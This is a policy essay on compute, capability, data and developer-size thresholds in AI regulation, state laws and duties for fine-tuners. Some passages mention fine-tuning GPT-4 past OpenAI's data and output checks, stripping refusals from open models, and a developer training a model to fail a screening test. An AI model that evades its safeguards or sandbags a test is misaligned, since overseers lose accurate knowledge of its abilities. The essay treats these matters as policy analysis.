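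The lower threshold for biological models is a reasonable rough correction. Specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. Evo 2 used about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a fortieth of the general threshold but 22 times the biological one.

Heim and Koessler nevertheless doubted that a compute threshold suits such tools. Researchers have not established that more compute reliably makes the tools more capable, and data quality matters much more than it does for chat models. Many more people can also afford the compute. At the prices above, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, which is within reach of a university group with a decent grant.

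The threshold also did not depend on which organisms the data came from. A model trained only on crop genomes counted the same as one trained only on the genomes of viruses that infect people. Suppose the lab in Case C trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion nucleotides. This takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold, whatever organisms the nucleotides come from. Since the rule covered only models trained on "primarily" biological data, a model trained on one third DNA and two thirds ordinary text would presumably have been outside it.

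These are good reasons not to base heavy duties on the number, but weaker reasons not to require developers to notify the government. Notification takes little work and would at least have let the government know that the models existed.

### How to write a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a predefined ability at which a developer has to add safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written such thresholds into their policies, covering, for example, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

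Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Some industries limit risk directly. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI nearly that well, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that a regulator or company decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capability would create more risk than that, and then base its decisions mainly on tests of that capability.

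An invented example shows how the steps connect. A regulator decides that releasing a model may add at most €1 million a year in expected damage from amateur cyberattacks. It estimates that 1,000 amateurs would try to use the model for an attack each year, that none would succeed without it, and that a successful attack does €50,000 of damage. The highest acceptable success rate $p$ is then

$$1{,}000 \times p \times 50{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000, \quad \text{so } p = 2\%.$$

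A model reaches the capability threshold if it lets an amateur succeed in 2% of attempts. A developer could test this with simulated attacks. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the developer needs 150 attempts, all failures, to rule out a rate of 2% or higher. If the regulator has underestimated the number of amateurs and 10,000 would try, the threshold falls to 0.2% and the test needs 1,500 failures. The result is therefore only as reliable as the regulator's guess about how many people would attempt the crime.

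Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answers a lot, and that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A model's failures on a test might only show that the tester was bad at asking. A serious evaluation therefore includes fine-tuning the model to bring out everything it can do. This is particularly important for models with open weights, because anyone can fine-tune them after release.

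### The incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability threshold gives developers "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating their own models. If duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer can avoid them by not testing for one. Their paper is about the largest companies, which at least have safety teams and reputations to protect. The problem is arguably worse for small developers, because a large company would have to stop tests it already runs, while a four-person lab could simply continue without any. A small lab that did test its model could end up with months of extra work that a less careful lab would avoid.

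The objection holds for thresholds that depend on what the developer happens to know, but not for every rule about capability. A toy maker can't escape the American lead limit by not knowing whether its toys contain lead, because the law relies on laboratory tests of the toys. The equivalent for AI is a short, cheap test that every developer of a certain kind of model has to run, whatever they expect it to show. The evaluation group METR has written a template for quick screening that could serve as a starting point. A developer could still train a model to do badly on the test, but that takes deliberate effort, and if the weights are open, anyone can download them and repeat the test or try a different one.

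Mandatory screening only makes sense where the result is in doubt. If every uploader had to test every recipe adapter for knowledge of pathogens, the tests would mostly measure the same few popular base models repeatedly.

A legislature could also base the duty on the training data. The lab in Case C knows which organisms are in its data before training begins, and it can answer a question about them in a minute, without a dangerous experiment. It could hardly claim not to know, since it assembled the data itself. It could lie, and outsiders would find that hard to detect from the weights. Still, a regulator can punish a false declaration, but would have no evidence if the duty depended on a test that nobody ran.

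A data trigger would still misclassify some models. Some models trained on listed viruses will be useless to an attacker, and a model might learn something dangerous from unlisted organisms. A data trigger works best when the danger comes from a recognisable kind of data. It would work badly for chat models, because the dangerous material is scattered through trillions of words of ordinary text.

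### The recipe adapter and the genome model

Compute and capability thresholds are of little use in Case B, where the harm comes from how employers use a ranking, or in Case D, where it comes from whose face an adapter reproduces. Cases A and C are better tests of these thresholds. The table assumes that the genome model in Case C is as large as Evo 2.

| Rule | Case A: recipe adapter | Case C: genome model |
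|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP for any model | Exempt | Exempt, which is a mistake |
| 10^23 FLOP for biological data | Doesn't apply | Covered, even if the data is all crops |
| Capability threshold | Almost certainly below it | Aimed at the right thing, but with no agreed test |
| Data trigger for listed viruses | Exempt | Covered only if the viruses are in the data |

Every rule in the table exempts the recipe adapter, which is right for catastrophic risks. None of the rules would show whether adaptation had made the model answer requests it previously refused, so requiring a test of refusals before and after adaptation needs a different justification.

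Under a capability threshold, the hobbyist could find out whether the adapter scored above some screening mark, but not whether it had the dangerous ability that the mark is supposed to indicate. A public multiple-choice test on biology or hacking would run on the graphics card from Case A. But a high score shows only that the model has some knowledge, not that it would help anyone do harm, and judging longer answers about pathogens takes an expert.

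Most hobbyists shouldn't need to test whether their models cross a capability threshold. Heim and Koessler think that developers needn't repeat capability tests for minor variations of a model that someone has already evaluated. Fine-tuning a model on recipes teaches it nothing about weapons, so the upstream developer's result should still apply, but only if that developer tested the model without refusals. If it tested the ordinary chat model, a low score may just mean that the model declined to answer. The recipe model refuses less, so it could score higher on the same test and cross the threshold even though the hobbyist added no dangerous capability. A sensible rule would require the upstream developer to run the test without refusals and publish the result.

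If the lab in Case C trained its model from scratch, it can't rely on anyone else's test result, but it has biologists, so it can run its own test much better than the hobbyist could. It can measure how well the model predicts the genomes of listed viruses, which would at least show whether leaving them out of the data had worked. That wouldn't show whether a sequence would function in a living cell, and the lab shouldn't make one to find out. If the viruses are in the data, or the model predicts them well anyway, it would be reasonable for outside experts to review the model before the lab uploads the weights.

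The same declaration should apply to anyone who trains the model further. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on a billion new nucleotides takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the old biological threshold. Asking about the new data will show whether it matters, which counting the compute for the modification alone will not.

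## Thresholds based on the size of the developer

A developer-based threshold depends on the developer, usually on its revenue or research spending, while compute and capability thresholds require someone to measure the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for this approach, which they call entity-based regulation. Three American states now use a version of it.

### The case for regulating companies

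The argument starts from the claim that many risks come from a company's activity as a whole. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models, a skilled autonomous agent that knows no dangerous biology and a much weaker model that does. A rule applied to each model separately would miss the danger of using them together.

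Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of what its maker does later. American law regulates many financial services by company but regulates drugs mostly by product.

The comparison works well for a company that runs its own models for millions of users, but badly for a hobbyist who uploads a file. The hobbyist in Case A cannot change the copies of the recipe adapter that other people have downloaded, so the adapter is more like the drug than the bank. This premise is a good reason to supervise large companies as companies, but it gives little guidance on small developers who publish open weights.

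The second premise is that companies change more slowly than models. Even in 2025, developers were adjusting their models' weights almost weekly, as Ball (2025) noted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A rule that applies to each "new model" must define the term. A definition that covers every minor update would require paperwork for each one, while a narrower definition could miss an important change. Under an entity-based rule, a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models. Legislators can also track the five to ten American companies at the frontier more easily than all of those companies' models.

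The last premise is that a high threshold spares small companies and lets regulators concentrate their few experts where the risks are greatest. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, counting only research on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. They offer the figure as an illustration and also suggest hybrids, such as a rule for any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. A billion dollars is several hundred times the annual turnover of the hiring firm in Case B. A spending threshold also gives developers no reason to avoid testing, because test results don't change how much a company has spent.

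### Dangerous models below the line

A developer could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this trick. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means treating a company and its owners as one, and bank regulators consider whether companies are under common control. An attempt to hide a frontier developer would also be conspicuous, because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. This argument is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent partners.

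A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and think a law for the largest companies would still be necessary, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms made such systems, a separate entity-based law might work. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attacks.

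Ball's earlier paper supports starting with the largest companies anyway, because their models give the government a preview of what many other people will soon have. This argument works well for general-purpose models but fails for Evo 2, the genome model in Case C. A non-profit laboratory built Evo 2, so a regulator that watched only the big chatbot companies would have had no preview. At the chip prices used in the previous section, the computing for Evo 2 would have cost about $1.5 million, far below any threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. Their definition of research would probably exclude a DNA model even if the laboratory had spent a billion dollars on it.

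Their suggestion of a separate law is more promising for Case C, since perhaps only a few dozen groups train large models on the genomes of dangerous viruses. But such a law would have to identify these groups by what they do rather than by their size.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave narrow systems out of their proposal, noting that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. A size threshold would be useless for the image adapter in Case D, because nobody can look up the revenue of an anonymous account. California deals with part of this problem through AB 621. The law has let people sue those who create or help distribute nonconsensual sexual deepfakes since January 2026, according to Curl (2025) in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. It concerns the images, so it may not apply to someone who uploaded only the adapter.

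### Three state laws with the same thresholds

California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose "annual gross revenues", combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.

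New York and Illinois have copied these definitions almost word for word. The table uses the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in March 2026 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
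| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report on risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit |

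A company that exceeds only the compute threshold still has to report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. When the company releases a frontier model, it also has to publish its website address, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. These items fit in a short model card and include no test results.

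This is a sensible way to use a size threshold, because every frontier developer has the inexpensive duties and only those above the revenue threshold have the expensive ones. In California and New York, only large frontier developers face the main civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

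None of the four developers comes close to either group. Even the base model under the recipe adapter took less than 1% of the compute threshold. The California legislature intended this result, writing in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also found that models from such companies may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Ball and Ramakrishnan make much the same concession. The laws treat expert-level help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, but they would not apply to a genome model that gave such help.

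### Revenue is not the same as resources

The state laws consider a developer's size only if its model exceeds the compute threshold, so they also have that threshold's weaknesses. The Illinois law covers Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. But most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the compute threshold, so the laws don't require a report on them, however large the company is. A purely entity-based rule could cover all of them.

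Revenue is also a doubtful measure of what a developer can afford. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a frontier model without becoming a "large" developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), avoids this problem by proposing a federal law for developers that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

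Revenue thresholds create the opposite problem for universities, because a small laboratory can count as a large developer. A large research university can take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and all of that could count as the revenue of a four-person laboratory inside it. If the laboratory trained a frontier model, it would have the same duties as OpenAI. New York avoids this by exempting accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The exemption makes little practical difference today because few universities can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

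California's Department of Technology will review the state's thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this. It can only recommend changes, so changing the thresholds still requires a new law.

### Does fine-tuning someone else's frontier model count?

All three laws count the compute for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A hobbyist might spend three hours fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The laws could be read as counting only the compute used in those three hours, or as adding it to the original total, which would make the hobbyist a frontier developer.

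Curl thinks the California text seems to support the second reading, but notes that developers such as Alibaba don't always publish their compute, so a fine-tuner may not know whether the base model is above the threshold. The second reading could also cover companies the law was never meant for. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and has more than $500 million in revenue, might become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. Under the first reading, though, companies such as Character.AI could fine-tune a powerful open model and offer it to the public with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

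The hobbyist has a fairly strong argument, based on the exact wording, that they are not a frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone who fine-tunes for three hours hasn't used that much, regardless of how much the upstream developer used. Even if a court added the two amounts together, the hobbyist would have only the lighter duties because their revenue is below the threshold for the heavier ones.

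California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, was clearer on this point. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer would have remained responsible for a model if the fine-tuner spent less than $10 million. The New York law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

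### A data disclosure law with no size threshold

Another California law, AB 2013, may well apply to the hobbyist. It requires anyone who develops a generative AI system or service to post documentation about its training data on their website before Californians can use it. The legislature's summary, in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), mentions no minimum size and includes any "substantial modification" of a system released since 2022. The statute defines this term to include fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. The law also applies to free releases.

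As worded, the law covers fine-tuners of any size. The main doubt is whether an adapter alone is a "system or service", a question that also arises under the EU's rules. The law would much more clearly cover a hobbyist who puts the recipe adapter into a free public cooking chatbot.

The documentation is a high-level summary covering twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of examples, and whether the data contains copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text. The law refers to data "used by the developer", so the hobbyist presumably has to describe only the recipes and can leave the base model's data to the upstream developer. The one-screen model card already contains most of this information, and adding the rest might take half an hour. The law sets no penalty of its own.

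California therefore requires more of a hobbyist here than the EU does, since the EU requires a training summary only from providers of general-purpose models, and the hobbyist is far below the one-third threshold. The duty is so light that a size exemption would save very little. It also does little for the safety of the recipe adapter, because a list of cookery sites doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

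A similar summary would be far more useful for Case C, because a list of genome databases would at least suggest which organisms the model had learned from. But AB 2013 probably wasn't written with DNA in mind, and its definition of generative AI lists text, images, video and audio as examples. For Case D, the law would in principle require the uploader to disclose where the photographs came from, but an anonymous account that makes deepfake tools is unlikely to comply.

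### Federal pre-emption

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the federal attempts to override them so far. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026, a White House framework called for a minimally burdensome national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and so have no effect.

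The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law, and no court seems to have settled the question. Pressure can still change state law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one, based mainly on notices, before any court had decided the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against the original.

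Congress could override state laws more securely. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that would have done so for three years. Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan, whose party takes control of the House in January, has since proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive.

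This dispute matters less to small developers than the publicity suggests. The three areas are the ones that the California, New York and Illinois laws regulate, and those laws hardly affect small developers. AB 2013 concerns training data, which doesn't obviously belong to any of the three, so the hobbyist might still have to do the paperwork even if the bill passes in its current form. The bill would also preserve generally applicable law and state rules for those who use AI systems, so an employer who bought the hiring model in Case B would still have to obey state discrimination law.

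### Whether uniform rules favour large companies

Supporters of size thresholds often argue that rules without them entrench incumbents. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue similarly that a high spending threshold would reduce regulatory pressure towards market concentration. Many compliance costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small company's revenue. For example, the quality management system that could cost the hiring firm up to 22% of its annual turnover would cost a company with €500 million in turnover less than 0.1%.

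Other fields provide some evidence for this effect. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut back on outside technology suppliers. Smaller suppliers lost more business than Google did, which made the market more concentrated for at least a few months. The law had few exemptions for small firms.

There is almost no direct evidence on AI safety laws, because the California law is less than a year old and the other two have not started to apply. Maldonado calls duties on companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk "a compliance tax" but doesn't measure its size. She cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, the compute threshold will exempt fewer and fewer companies, and small ones will have to rely mainly on the revenue threshold for exemption.

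Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. France, where several labour rules start at 50 employees, has unusually many firms with 49. Companies are unlikely to hold themselves below a threshold of $500 million in revenue, because they would have to give up valuable sales to avoid writing a safety framework and paying for an audit. A threshold of ten employees for an expensive testing requirement would be much more likely to stop firms from growing.

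Timing is a more realistic problem with the state thresholds. They use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up that passes $500 million in March 2027 won't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. AI companies can grow enormously in nine months, and their models can reach millions of users.

### Releasing through a small partner

A large company could also try to avoid the heavier duties by letting a small partner publish its model. The state laws block the simplest version of this. They count a subsidiary's revenue together with its parent's, and they treat the company that trains a frontier model as the model's developer even if someone else releases it. They also count handing the weights to a partner for release as deployment, which triggers the duty to publish a report.

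Two gaps remain. A large company could give a model's weights to an independent start-up for further development without deploying the model, because making it available mainly for "developing or evaluating" it doesn't count as deployment. The start-up could then fine-tune the model and release the result. If only the start-up's own compute counts, it isn't a frontier developer. It could instead train a smaller model on the large one's answers and stay below 10^26 FLOP. An investor with a minority stake may not control the start-up, in which case the investor's revenue wouldn't count either.

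No company is known to have done this, and large companies have commercial reasons not to give away their best models. But a regulator could easily mistake such a partner for an ordinary small developer. Asking who paid for the compute and who supplied the weights or training data would reveal more than checking the partner's own revenue.

### When an exemption leaves people unprotected

Size thresholds are much harder to justify for duties that protect particular people from a model's decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other important services, but exempted companies that the federal government classifies as small businesses. They criticise the bill as too broad, since even advertising a job on social media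 might have required an assessment.

The bill would have covered too little in Case B. The hiring firm has twelve employees, so it would very likely have been exempt, and the applicants it ranks would have lost the bill's protection. The exemption would also have let the firm undercut a larger competitor that had to pay for bias testing. The EU avoids most of this problem by keeping the test and shortening the paperwork.

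## Whether the duty belongs to the original developer, the fine-tuner or the host

A size threshold can determine how much a developer has to do, but a published adapter has more than one developer. One organisation trained the base model, someone else fine-tuned it, and a host distributes the result. A law could make any of the three responsible for checking whether the recipe adapter in Case A refuses fewer harmful requests than its base model.

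Williams and colleagues wrote the most thorough analysis of how to divide duties between upstream and downstream developers. They focus mainly on the EU and the UK and leave hosts to later research.

### What each of them knows

The upstream developer knows how the base model learned to refuse, what its training data contained and how it performed in tests, but can't predict what thousands of strangers will train the model on. The hobbyist knows the recipes and the purpose of the adapter, but may not know how the upstream developer made the model safe, and so may not know what fine-tuning could damage.

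Access matters too. Someone with the weights can test and repair a model fairly freely, but someone who fine-tunes it through a company's online service may notice a problem and be unable to fix it.

The host knows little about a model's original training or its fine-tuning. It does have the declared lineages and download counts of millions of models, and it can contact the people who uploaded them.

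### When to regulate a fine-tuner at all

Ideally, Williams and colleagues argue, a fine-tuner should have legal duties only if two conditions hold:

1. The modification has raised a risk to an unacceptable level or created a new unacceptable risk, or is likely enough to have done so.
2. A duty on the fine-tuner, in addition to any duty on the upstream developer, would meaningfully reduce that risk.

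The recipe adapter fails the first condition, at least for catastrophic risks, because recipes add no dangerous knowledge and less restricted models are freely available. The popular "uncensored" version of Qwen comes closer, since its developer seems to have removed the safeguards on purpose. But so many people already have that model that a new duty would do little now, so the duty would have to apply before release to meet the second condition. The adapter in Case D easily meets the first condition if the risk is to the woman it depicts, but meeting the second depends on whether anyone can identify the uploader.

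A statute can't simply repeat these conditions, because whether a risk is unacceptable is a matter of judgment. Legislators could use specific criteria, such as an amount of compute, or general ones, such as having reason to believe that a modification is dangerous. Specific criteria are easy to apply but miss methods of removing safeguards that take little compute. General criteria fit the law's aim better and need fewer updates, but they leave hobbyists unsure whether the law applies to them.

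### Three options and a sequence

Williams and colleagues describe three broad options. The table splits the last one, which involves no new regulation, into its two forms.

| Option | Main merit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate fine-tuners | Authorities can act directly against a risky modification | It covers a huge and varied group, many of whom can't find or fix the risks |
| Regulate upstream developers | It keeps the rules to a few organisations with money and expertise | They can't foresee every modification, and authorities may have no power over the fine-tuner |
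| Rely on liability law | It can cover harms that nobody predicted | It acts only after the harm, and victims struggle to prove who caused it |
| Publish voluntary guidance | It needs no new law and lets a government try out a requirement | Developers can ignore it |

A government can combine these approaches, and Williams and colleagues propose that it publish guidance first. When it regulates upstream developers, it should require them to consider how others might modify their models. It should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate some fine-tuners if the earlier steps are not enough.

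Their guidance for fine-tuners is mostly about choosing a base model. They would advise a small developer to modify only models whose developers provide documentation, accept incident reports and have a policy on responsible use. This is good advice for a hobbyist, who can choose a better-documented model for free but can't make a large company write the missing documentation.

The order is sensible, but its last step depends on evidence that nobody collects systematically. Unless people who investigate AI misuse start asking which model was involved and who had changed it, a government could wait indefinitely for proof that it needs to act.

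### Which fine-tuners the proposal would cover

Williams and colleagues also sketch how a law could select the fine-tuners who need duties. It asks up to three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the fine-tuner has no duties.
2. Did the fine-tuner significantly alter its safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, does the fine-tuner have another reason to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the duties also apply.

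Reasons of the last kind include a warning from the upstream developer, a large improvement at tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute. In the sketch, the suggested starting point for compute is a tenth of the threshold that brings original models under the law. If that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth would be 10^24 FLOP, about 700,000 times the compute used for the recipe adapter.

A fine-tuner covered by the law would have to register the model, the changes and the intended use. They would also have to show that the risk is still acceptable, or that they have reduced it, for example by adding safeguards or restricting where the model runs.

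The first question is meant to keep the law from reaching models that nobody otherwise regulates. Its effect depends entirely on the law in question. The EU's general-purpose rules cover the recipe adapter's base model, but the American state laws don't, and a genome model like the one in Case C is probably outside both. If someone trained that genome model further on dangerous viruses, the sketch would impose no duty, because the original was unregulated.

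The second question is a better criterion than the EU's present rule for modifiers, which depends mostly on compute. That criterion would cover the developer of the uncensored Qwen model if the law regulated the base model. Williams and colleagues add that a fine-tuner could be exempt if the upstream developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. A single test by the upstream developer could then exempt thousands of hobbyists without their having to prove anything themselves.

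The word "knowingly" discourages testing, though, as some capability thresholds do. A hobbyist who finds a large drop in refusals may have to register, while one who never tests can honestly claim ignorance. A legislature could remove this penalty for testing by considering only what a developer intended or expected during training, and by exempting anyone who publishes their test results.

### What upstream developers could do

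An upstream developer can foresee the most common modifications, though not all of them. Before release, it could train twenty adapters on ordinary data such as recipes, computer code and customer-service chats, then publish how each one changed the refusal rate. At three hours each, the training would take 60 hours on a hobbyist's graphics card. If downstream developers instead spent one hour testing each of the 170,000 models derived from Qwen, the work would take about 100 working years in total.

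The hobbyist could use the published results to estimate the range of likely outcomes and perhaps to find a safer training recipe, but not to learn what happened to a particular adapter.

An upstream developer can also leave a safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a buffer. Suppose a regulator requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 60 on a test of hacking skills, and the upstream developer finds fine-tuning can add up to 12 points. The developer should then treat 48 as the limit for the base model. Some large developers already include such margins in their capability assessments.

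Many other upstream duties require continuing control over the model, which a developer loses on publishing the weights:

| Upstream duty | Closed model, fine-tuned through the developer's service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test typical fine-tunes | Possible | Possible before release |
| Leave a safety margin | Possible | Possible, but it has to allow for someone removing every safeguard |
| Pass on documentation | Possible | Possible |
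| Check who the fine-tuners are | Possible | Only for people who download from the official page |
| Monitor what they train on | Possible, with gaps | Impossible |
| Limit the amount of fine-tuning | Possible | Impossible |
| Withdraw access | Possible | Impossible for copies people already have |

Monitoring has gaps even with closed models. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past the checks on both the training data and the model's answers. Closer monitoring might catch more of this, but it could require a company to store its customers' data and conversations for long periods.

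A law could go further and make upstream developers responsible for whatever others do to their models. This would probably hurt small developers more than giving them a modest duty of their own. A large company's safest response would be to forbid fine-tuning or stop publishing weights, which could leave hobbyists with no base model to adapt. Upstream duties should therefore cover what a developer can do before release, such as testing and documentation, but not require it to guarantee every derivative.

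### The comparison with aircraft

Aviation regulators have long dealt with people who modify someone else's product. In the US and the EU, an aircraft needs a type certificate before commercial use, to prove that its design meets the safety rules. A company that wants to add fuel-saving winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, according to Williams and colleagues. It has to test and document how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, since a well-made part can still make a plane less safe. Regulators treat minor changes more lightly and may require a new certificate for an extensive redesign.

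Fine-tuners should test the whole model, although EU cybersecurity law is more lenient about modified products. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), someone who substantially modifies a product has duties only for the modified parts if the change doesn't affect the security of the whole. That makes sense for software with separate modules, but a LoRA adapter changes matrices that the model may use for any answer, so someone who fine-tunes a model for recipes can't test the recipe "part" on its own.

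The comparison with aircraft fails on how to tell minor changes from major ones. An engineer can often judge a change to an aircraft from its effect on weight, balance and structural strength. The hobbyist can't judge a change to a model by looking at a file of recipes, and so would have to run the test to find out whether the change was minor enough to skip it.

Aviation authorities start from a certified design and can ground an aircraft that turns out to be dangerous. Most base models have never had to pass a similar inspection, and nobody can force all the copies out of use. Thousands of new models appear each day, so regulators cannot approve ordinary adapters before release. A short test of the whole model is the part of the aviation system worth copying.

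### Who pays when something goes wrong

Liability law lets developers decide which precautions to take and makes them pay if their product causes harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revises the liability rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court has to presume it, provided the victim shows that it is likely.

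This partly answers the objection that victims know too little about AI models to win a case. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also protects hobbyists, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under its preamble, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the software's author is not.

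Suppose a company sells a cooking app that uses the recipe adapter, and a customer gets food poisoning because the app gave too short a cooking time for chicken. The company may have to pay, but the hobbyist doesn't. The company could argue that a cooking time is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product, but it isn't clear whether a court would agree. Still, the company is the right party to bear the risk, since it earns money from the app and can test the adapter before selling the app.

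A hobbyist who sells the adapter loses this protection. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Modifiers have a defence if they can prove that the defect relates to a part their modification didn't affect. For a fine-tuned model, this is hard to prove without a before-and-after test showing that the base model had the same fault. Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

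Small software firms get one further concession. A larger company that builds a small firm's component into its product can normally recover money from that firm if it has to compensate a victim, but the two can agree by contract that it won't. The agreement doesn't limit the victim's claim against either of them.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so an applicant unfairly rejected by the hiring model in Case B needs to rely on other laws. The woman in Case D may well suffer psychological harm that the directive covers, but she would have to find the uploader, show that they acted commercially, and persuade a court that the adapter is defective even though it does what its maker intended.

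Outside this directive, courts generally ask whether a developer took reasonable care. Williams and colleagues point out that official guidance could influence what courts consider reasonable. If a government recommended a one-hour test for fine-tuned chat models, a firm that skipped it would look careless, even though no law required it.

### The open-source steward

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), places security duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices. It also creates a role with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but don't sell it. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027.

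Under the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), a steward must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. According to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, if a steward neglects its duties, authorities can order it to take corrective action. Only organisations can be stewards. According to Orrick, an individual who offers both a free and a paid version of a program has no duties under the act for the free one.

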